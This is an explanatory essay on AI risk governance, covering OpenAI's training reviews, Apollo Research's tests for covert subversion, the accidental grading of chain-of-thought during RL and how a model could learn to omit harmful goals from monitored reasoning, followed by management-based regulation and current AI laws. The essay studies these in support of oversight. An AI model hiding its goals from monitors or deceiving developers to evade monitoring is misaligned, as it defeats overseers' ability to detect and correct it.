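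The September guidelines cover only RL training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends the reviews to later stages. A model starts in research environments with no live internet access, then goes to OpenAI's employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. During training, OpenAI trusts a model's behaviour least and depends most on sandboxes and monitoring. It has to rely more on that behaviour later, when employees connect the model to the internet and to internal systems. According to ITHome, OpenAI can now stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order.

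Outside assessors may be able to check some of this. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will assess four claims.

| Claim | Where the evidence comes from |
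|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records of changes made during training |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Tests of the models |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs of what the models did |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The models' written reasoning and the monitoring systems |

If the first claim failed, the second would be harder to rely on, because a model whose training rewarded subversion might also have learned to hide it from tests. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access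 as employees.

David Robinson, who led safety transparency work at OpenAI before resigning, doubts that the industry is close to the standards it cites. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as writing that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear power and aviation do.

### When graders read a model's reasoning

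One of the September rules is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI values this text because, according to its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. At the end of November 2026, the company proposed that developers be required to show sufficient safeguards before they pass certain levels of capability. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), it wants the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

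Suppose a grader can read the model's chain of thought during training, and gives low scores when the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model may learn not to cheat, or only not to mention cheating. If the cheating is hard to spot, the trained model looks the same in both cases. To judge how far to trust a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating, an examiner has to know whether graders could read the chain of thought during training.

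In a post on how well models can control their own chains of thought, Korbak, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI refer to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to train directly on the reasoning of its most capable models. The post also announces a new safety measurement that OpenAI would report from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards. However, some of the graders used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking had received its chains of thought.

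#### What OpenAI found

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded its models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL) when it ran a new detection system over past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's findings in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's training attempts. Anthropic had made a similar error, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of RL episodes for three of its models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

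The process record could show that the mistake had happened, but not what it did to the models. OpenAI looked for an effect in three ways:

- It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not. They disagreed about as often as two graders that saw no reasoning and had slightly different instructions.
- It measured how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, at several points in the affected training. This monitorability score stayed roughly constant. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
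- It ran experiments that deliberately trained models on their reasoning, all but one with more affected samples than any released model. The properties that it measured did not change substantially.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on the models' monitorability.

#### What the tests could not exclude

Redwood Research mostly agrees. The tests make a large effect unlikely, but they could have missed a small, specific one. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking might have mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader might have lowered its score only in those. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or about one training attempt in 67,000. (The review gives a share ten times larger, apparently by mistake.) Over a long training run, the model could learn to leave out such remarks while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same, so the monitorability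 score would not change.

The comparison of graders cannot rule this out. The reviewer estimates that seeing the reasoning could have changed 1% of the scores without showing up in OpenAI's measurements. Whether so little pressure matters depends on how much training there was. The reviewer guesses that the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI knows the true figure but treats it as commercially sensitive. Its experiments are reassuring about the properties they measured, but a habit of mentioning rare, alarming goals might disappear faster than those properties.

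The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake had added about deploying the models, and gave perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning harmful goals or similar things. Even then, a model that tried to do damage would probably still reveal it in its reasoning. The greater harm would be missing the warning that something was wrong with the model, and later models trained partly on its outputs could inherit the problem.

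How convincing the evidence is also depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. The company added answers to its post after the reviewer asked for missing facts, but several claims still rested on evidence that it had not shared. The conclusion looks reasonable if readers assume that the company is candid, but if they assume that it might report selectively, the post is, in the reviewer's words, "absolutely not convincing".

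Future models' reasoning could become less informative even if graders never see it. Training on a model's final answers can also change how it writes its reasoning, and a new model can pick up bad habits from an older model's outputs. The review suggests that either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, so keeping graders away from the reasoning would be only weak evidence that it is still informative. The reviewer was more troubled that an error of this kind had reached several released models at two companies before anyone caught it. If AI systems take over much of the work of building new models, similar errors may become more common and more dangerous.

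## Regulating how a developer manages risk instead of what its product does

OpenAI wrote its own rules for reviewing training runs and can change them. A government could require this kind of planning without telling a company how to train its models or what results to achieve. Legal scholars call this management-based regulation. US food processors and chemical plants have worked under such rules since the 1990s, so there is some evidence of what the rules accomplish.

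### Three stages at which a rule can act

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage at which they intervene.

| Type of rule | Stage | Example from food safety |
|---|---|---|
| Management-based | Planning | A meat plant must work out where contamination could occur and write procedures to prevent it |
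| Technology-based | Acting | A dairy must heat milk to 72°C for at least 15 seconds |
| Performance-based | Output | Samples of a plant's meat must stay within set limits for *Salmonella* |

The management-based rules for food are known as HACCP, short for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A firm has to:

1. draw a flow chart of its production and identify what could go wrong at each stage;
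2. find the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level;
3. set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature;
4. decide how and how often to check that limit;
5. plan what to do after a breach, including how to keep the affected food off the market;
6. keep records that inspectors can read.

The firm chooses the limits and procedures itself. US regulators don't approve the plan in advance, but they can later find that it falls short.

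Technology-based rules work well when an industry's firms operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, because one good method then suits every firm. Performance-based rules work well when the government can measure results cheaply. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds.

Food safety is hard to regulate by results. US meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but they cover few samples, and perishable food sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. Food companies also differ too much for regulators to prescribe one method. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two juice processors use the same source of ingredients or identical facilities, even when they make comparable products. Chemical accidents are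 even harder to regulate by results, because they are rare and no simple test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely. The US workplace safety agency requires more than 25,000 facilities to plan for chemical hazards.

### When planning does not pay

A firm may plan for safety even when no law requires it to. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that a safety study will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. The study is then worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that.

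Now suppose a regulator can force the firm to act on whatever it finds. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a change that benefits only the public and costs the firm $2 million. The study's average value to the firm falls to −$100,000, and the firm would refuse it even if it were free. Forcing firms to carry out their plans can therefore discourage them from planning, and it gives those that do plan a reason to hide what they find.

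The regulator must also penalise failure to plan. If the study costs $50,000, the expected penalty for skipping it must exceed $150,000. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $1.5 million.

AI developers face a similar choice. They can search hard for signs of deception and risk finding something that forces them to hold back a profitable model, or they can search carelessly and release on schedule. Penalising careless searches helps only if the regulator can recognise them.

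Some rules require firms only to plan. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing their use of these chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. The state expects firms to act when they discover changes that save money, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure relies on the firms' own reports, and some firms might have made the changes without the requirement.

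A rule that regulates how a developer manages risk instead of what its product does would probably be too weak for severe AI risks. A developer has its own reasons to prevent a chatbot from insulting customers. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little financial reason to guard against harms much larger than that.

### The argument for applying this to AI

Coglianese has made the case for AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, compare a fixed rule to a roadside barrier, which works only if somebody knows in advance where the road runs. A leash lets a dog explore but requires a person to hold it. Their argument has four premises:

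- AI systems vary too much, and change too fast, for a regulator to prescribe how to build them.
- Regulators cannot measure many of the results that matter.
- Developers know more about their systems than regulators do.
- Developers will use that knowledge to reduce risk if the law makes them plan and auditors check that they do.

Coglianese and Crum illustrate the argument with a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not classify her consistently. The person supposed to supervise the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation, but it shows how such a rule could make a company look for failures and let someone else check, without the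 regulator having to foresee each failure.

#### Variety

The claim about variety is true of AI as a whole, which includes cancer screening, film recommendations and chatbots. Technical rules can also fail to achieve their purpose. For example, banning race as an input would not end discrimination, because a model can learn the same pattern from postal codes.

The claim is weaker for the few companies that build the most capable language models, which use broadly similar methods. However, Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its technology is also stable over time, and this technology is not. That instability is a good reason to avoid a detailed technical code, but it does not exclude a few specific requirements, such as OpenAI's own rule that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted rules like this alongside planning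 duties. In their example, a chatbot asked for instructions on self-harm would have to respond with details of a crisis hotline.

#### Measurement

Coglianese and Crum (2025) explain in *Regulating Multifunctionality* why performance standards work for narrow uses but not for general models. A model that takes restaurant orders is easy to test. If the restaurant then lets it answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill someone, and the original test would not have covered that use. Firms can also learn to score well on a test without reducing the real problem.

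Some results are hard for regulators to measure, because detecting rare failures takes many trials and a model may recognise that it is being tested. But regulators can measure others well, such as how often a model gives harmful replies to ordinary questions. These limits therefore justify adding planning duties to performance standards, but not replacing those standards.

Coglianese and Crum consider two other approaches. Disclosure rules could make companies publish test results, but consumers struggle to understand the technical documents that developers publish now. Liability makes companies pay for harm without requiring the government to predict it. But liability applies only after the harm, and victims may have trouble proving which of several companies caused it.

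#### What developers know

US rules require juice processors to reduce the most resistant relevant bacteria in their juice by a factor of 100,000. Microbiologists have measured how heat and time kill bacteria, so a processor can choose a temperature and heating time that meet this target.

An AI developer has the data, code and logs that a regulator lacks. But nobody knows which step of training prevents deception, or what limit to set there. Developers can also be wrong about their own process, as OpenAI was when it accidentally graded its models' reasoning. Both problems weaken the comparison with food processing, but they aren't a reason for regulators to prescribe the methods instead, because regulators know even less.

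Whether developers would use their knowledge well depends on their incentives and on enforcement. The only substantial evidence on this comes from other industries.

### What happened in factories and food plants

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 US states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using records of just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country, she compared changes at plants under the rules with changes at other plants, because chemical releases might have fallen everywhere for other reasons, such as better equipment. For example, if releases fell by 30% in the states with rules and 20% elsewhere, only the extra 10 percentage points would count as evidence for the rules.

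Plants under the rules reduced their total releases more than other plants did, and they were more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical. This is better evidence than a survey of satisfied firms, but states that adopt such rules may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution. Total pounds released is also a crude measure of harm, because a plant can lower it by replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a dangerous one.

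The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring by regulators can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports. Reported releases can therefore fall without any change in pollution, or rise because firms report more honestly. The same could happen under a rule requiring AI developers to report incidents.

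Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett, which found that foodborne illness decreased after the FDA introduced HACCP for juice. But the juice rule contains the 100,000-fold target, and the meat rule came with limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Improvements under either rule are therefore evidence that planning works when combined with measurable requirements, and weaker evidence that it works alone.

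The effects may also fade. A plant's managers will probably find the cheapest improvements when they write their first plan, leaving less to find in later ones. Coglianese and Crum warn that managers can relax their efforts if regulators stop paying attention. An AI developer's products change faster than a factory's, so each new model might give planners more to find, but plans would also go out of date sooner.

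Even supporters of the approach are cautious. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash reviewed the evidence on environmental management and concluded that planning requirements can improve results, but that the improvements were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for this to be the main means of environmental protection. They also describe research by Robert Kagan and others on paper mills, whose managers ranged from "true believers", who went beyond their legal duties, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even the basic ones. A law can force both kinds of manager to write a plan, but it is much harder to make the laggards believe in it.

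### Compliance on paper

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made the best-known criticism in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that organisations then restructure themselves to be easy to audit. The audit reassures outsiders but gives them little information about what the organisation does. Critics of AI safety cases who warn of "paper safety" have a similar worry.

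This approach failed badly with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse. A German certification firm, TÜV Rheinland, approved the company's quality management system and made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its founder admitted that staff had hidden the evidence before visits. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong.

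Food auditors have failed too. In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, 96 points out of 100, even though the auditor had noted that the farm washed its melons without disinfectant. *Listeria* bacteria on the melons killed 33 people in an outbreak that began around the same time. Firms often choose and pay their own auditors, and Coglianese and Lazer point out that this gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

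Defenders can reply that such cases do not show that certification fails on average. Suppose 950 of 1,000 factories are certified, and that certification halves the risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. We would expect 9.5 accidents at the certified factories and one at the other 50. Judging certification requires comparing accident rates, as Bennear did with pollution.

The cases show that a certifier who reads only a company's records depends on the company's honesty. The EU responded to the implant scandal by requiring certifiers to make surprise visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product on those visits. For AI, the equivalent would be to let auditors examine the training logs and test the model themselves, at times the developer doesn't choose.

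#### Inspectors who know less than the firm

Management-based rules rely on firms knowing more than the government, which also makes the rules hard to enforce. A firm can leave a hazard out of its plan if inspectors are unlikely to find it, and is most tempted to do so when the hazard is expensive to fix. The omitted hazards are often ones that only the firm's expertise could reveal.

Coglianese and Lazer report that in the early years of HACCP in the US, the FDA could inspect fish processors only once a year. In about half of the inspections, the product line under review wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.

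Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but many inspectors lacked the training to judge whether a plant's plan was good and could check only whether the plant was following it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan.

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a government could afford to place experts at each one permanently, which it could not do at 25,000 chemical facilities. But the meat inspectors' experience suggests that a permanent presence helps little without expertise, and regulators would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts.

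A regulator can also make the duties more specific. Massachusetts asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which leaves an inspector little to enforce. By contrast, the US rule on chemical accidents lists eight topics that a plant's written procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown. That makes omissions easy to spot, but a firm can still cover all eight topics badly. A longer list also leaves firms less room to adapt their plans to their own risks.

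### The FDA's attempt to approve developers

In 2017 the FDA began testing whether it could judge companies instead of each of their products. Medical software changes often, and the FDA's usual review of a device before sale is slow by comparison. The agency chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for its Software Precertification Pilot Program.

Under the proposal, the FDA would first assess how a company develops software on five qualities: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. A precertified company could then sell some lower-risk software without a review and get a shorter review for riskier products. In return, it would monitor how its software performed in use and share the results with the FDA.

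The FDA reported in September 2022 that the approach was impractical under existing law, and that a new way of regulating fast-changing technology would need legislation from Congress. Few products were suitable for the pilot because it had to fit within an existing route for approving new types of device. In 2018, three US senators had questioned whether the FDA had the authority to go ahead.

The FDA never put the shortcut into force, so there is no record of whether highly rated companies go on to make safer software. Such a record would have been slow to build, because even after ten products without a serious fault, a company's fault rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A company that trains one or two major AI models a year would need five to ten years to produce ten models.

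Under the pilot, riskier products would have had a review in addition to the appraisal, and companies would have had to monitor all their products. A similar scheme for AI could give well-run developers faster reviews but still require testing of their most capable models.

### Why this differs from differential privacy

Differential privacy and management-based regulation both concern a process rather than a particular product. A proof about DP-SGD applies when the developer trains the model, because training as specified guarantees the stated ε. A management-based rule applies earlier, when the developer decides what to do.

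A regulator worried about models that memorise personal data could write any of the three types of rule:

- A management-based rule would make developers assess the risk and document their response. A developer could comply by writing a careful report that concludes that differential privacy is unnecessary.
- A technology-based rule would prescribe DP-SGD with a given clipping bound and amount of noise. Differential privacy's theorem directly supports a rule of this type.
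- A performance-based rule would require that specified extraction attacks on the finished model fail, which leaves out attacks that the regulator did not think of.

A rule requiring every training algorithm to have an ε of at most 2 would combine features of these types. Developers could choose their method, as under a performance-based rule, but inspectors would check the proof and the training run instead of testing the model.

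The theorem also supports a stronger conclusion than the evidence on planning, because it holds for every dataset and every person in it. Bennear's result is an average, so some plants may have polluted more after the rules took effect. The theorem applies unchanged to a new model or a new kind of data, whereas the effect of planning on chemical plants in the 1990s may not carry over to AI companies.

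A single audit can refute a stated ε, but no single accident could refute the claim that certification reduces risk on average, and Poly Implant Prothèse's fraud did not.

The juice rule comes closer to differential privacy than most management-based rules, because experiments link the treatment a processor chooses to the number of bacteria that survive. The link is measured rather than proven, but an inspector who confirms the temperature and time still learns something definite about the juice. Filtering documents out of the training data is one of the few similar steps AI developers can take. Most of what they would write in a safety plan has no measured effect on how dangerous the model is.

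## What current AI laws require to be shown, and about what

Since 2024, the EU and three US states have passed laws that require developers of powerful AI systems to manage the risks of those systems and document how they do it. Most of these duties concern how developers manage risk, but a few concern the finished product. Six US companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. The table shows the laws and the accord as they stood in December 2026.

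| Rule | What the developer must show | What this concerns | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | It identified the system's risks and reduced them to an acceptable level | Process | The developer or an accredited certifier, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 17 (from December 2027) | It has written procedures for design, testing, data and accountability | Company | As for Article 9 | As for Article 9 |
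| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | The system is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose | Finished system | As for Article 9 | As for Article 9 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | Test results, risk assessments, incident reports and security measures | Model and process | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
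| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | It published a safety framework and follows it | Company and process | The Attorney General, without routine audits | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same as in California | Company and process | A state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | The same, plus an independent audit every year | Company and process | An auditor whom the developer hires, a state agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
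| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside assessment and board oversight | Company and process | An outside auditor or evaluator | None |

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 counts a system as high-risk if, for example, it screens job applicants, scores people's credit or performs a safety function in a medical device. For these systems, Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The developer has to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against measures chosen in advance. Article 17 lists 13 matters that the developer's written procedures must cover. Article 15 requires the system itself to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the developer has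 to state its accuracy in the instructions.

A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants might have Article 17 procedures that require a bias test before each release, and an Article 9 file that records a problem the test found and what the company did about it. Neither document would show an employer how often the tool now rejects good applicants. The declared accuracy gives a better indication of this, but the Act sets no minimum for it.

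Developers check their own compliance for most systems that are not part of a regulated product. Accredited certifiers check other systems, including many medical devices. TÜV Rheinland was one such certifier when it approved the French implant maker's quality management system.

None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in July moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

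Systems already on sale when the process duties start are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Researchers could therefore test whether the duties work by comparing the error rates of exempt and covered hiring tools over several years, much as Bennear compared factories in different states. They would have to start measuring before December 2027 to allow for improvements that would have happened anyway.

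### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, if the models pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. These developers have to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

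Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. Signatories also write a report on each covered model, with its test results and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

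Of the laws in the table, these rules come closest to linking the process to the model, because the regulator can run its own tests and compare the results with a developer's claims. But a good test result would not show that the required process caused it. To establish that, the regulator would need to know how the model behaved before and after a particular safeguard was added.

### The three state laws

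SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office.

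*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this approach. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the claims.

Verification is the weaker half so far. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In October 2026, California added laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

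DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar except for the audits in Illinois. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

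Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor must decide whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they operate as intended. The auditor doesn't have to test the model, and a process can operate as intended without affecting the model.

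How much the audit can find also depends on what the developer promised. Suppose a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that completes more than 5% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. If it releases a model that completes 8%, the auditor can report a breach. If it had promised only to "consider" delaying release "where appropriate", almost any decision would comply.

The duty to report incidents produces evidence about models, but only about some failures. The Illinois definition of an incident covers a model that causes death or injury after its developer loses control of it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without injuring or deceiving anyone might not count.

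### Training compute and the choice of whom to regulate

Which models these laws cover depends on the number of operations used in training. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the three states set their threshold at 10²⁶. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 100,000 chips would reach the higher threshold in about 29 days. A regulator cannot determine the number of operations from a finished model's weights, so it has to rely on records of the training run.

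In the EU, exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In the states, the threshold is part of the definition. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

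Training compute is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer could train one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then train a much smaller one on its answers, and the smaller model may have many of the same abilities. The Illinois definition includes the compute used for a model's original training and any later fine-tuning, but its wording does not clearly include the compute used to train the larger model.

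Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should select companies instead of models. Their case runs roughly as follows:

- Training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities, because developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers.
- Some risks do not come from any one released model. A company might misuse an unreleased model internally, or a spy might steal its research.
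- A test based on the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, would spare universities and start-ups and would need less revision as training methods change.
- Governments already regulate banks and insurers as whole companies.

One objection to revenue thresholds is that small companies can build dangerous models too. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is exempt from the states' framework duties but still has to report incidents. Companies might also split up to stay below a threshold. Illinois guards against this by counting the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

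A second reply is that good companies can produce bad models, as OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a law could select companies by their spending and still require each of them to test every model. The states' heaviest duties depend on both compute and revenue. Illinois also requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, which partly addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's second point.

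### How good the published frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, and reduces them, and who makes the decisions. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the passages that supported it and a suggested improvement.

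Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and best-practice scores was widest for governance, at 20% and 75%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

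These scores measure how far the frameworks are from a demanding standard that SaferAI researchers had helped write, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They don't measure how safe the companies' models are, and a careful company could publish a vague document. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, and they accept that scoring involves judgment. Their conclusion still matters for the state laws, because outsiders have little basis for deciding whether a company has kept a vague commitment.

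The laws may encourage vague commitments. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Coglianese and Lazer identified a similar problem, in which firms avoid planning when a regulator can force them to act on what they find.

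### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its response to these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, too late to be included in the grading. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the company needs under the EU Code.

A developer has to define thresholds for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI uses three tiers for most types of risk. For cyberattacks, a model in the first tier gives about as much help as public sources, or some technical help with known methods. In the second, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In the third, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI tests each covered model before release to estimate its tier. It promises that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, it will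 not release the model without further safeguards.

Here a process duty does lead to evidence about the model, but the promise is hard to enforce. OpenAI's framework does not state which safeguards each tier requires, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, and it says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. Other promises are specific enough to audit, such as reviewing the framework at least every 12 months and publishing material changes within 30 days.

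OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law. Breaking a promise that appears only there may not violate the framework that SB 53 requires. If so, a state auditor would check the company against the less ambitious of its two documents, although false statements about either could still be illegal.

### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on September 29, 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves.

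The outside assessor, much like the auditor in Illinois, has to examine whether the controls work as intended. The four commitments don't include publishing the findings, so the public might learn nothing from even a thorough assessment about whether the controls made a model safer.

Congress may replace both the accord and the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

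### Evidence that the duties made a model safer

Nobody can yet repeat Bennear's comparison for the most capable models, because only a handful have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any developer whose models people can use in California is already subject to SB 53, wherever it is based.

It would take a long time to have enough models to tell whether the laws prevent serious incidents. Suppose the laws reduced the share of models that cause a serious incident from one in ten to one in twenty. A study with the usual statistical standards would need about 430 models with the laws and 430 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

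A regulator could also look for decisions that the law changed, such as a release that a company delayed because an audit found a breach. This would be better evidence than a complete file, but it could be hard to establish that the law caused the decision. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while SB 53 was in force, but it had also promised in its own framework not to release models with unacceptable risks. It might have withheld the model without the law or the promise.

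Individual safeguards are much easier to test than whole laws. A developer that adds a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks can run the model on the same 2,000 requests with and without the filter. If harmful answers fall from 400 to 100, the filter reduced them on those requests, and an outside evaluator could repeat the test with new ones. The transparency reports that Illinois requires must summarise risk assessments and the steps a developer took under its framework, but they do not have to compare results with and without each step. That comparison would give regulators evidence about which parts of the process affect the model, at least for failures common enough to measure.
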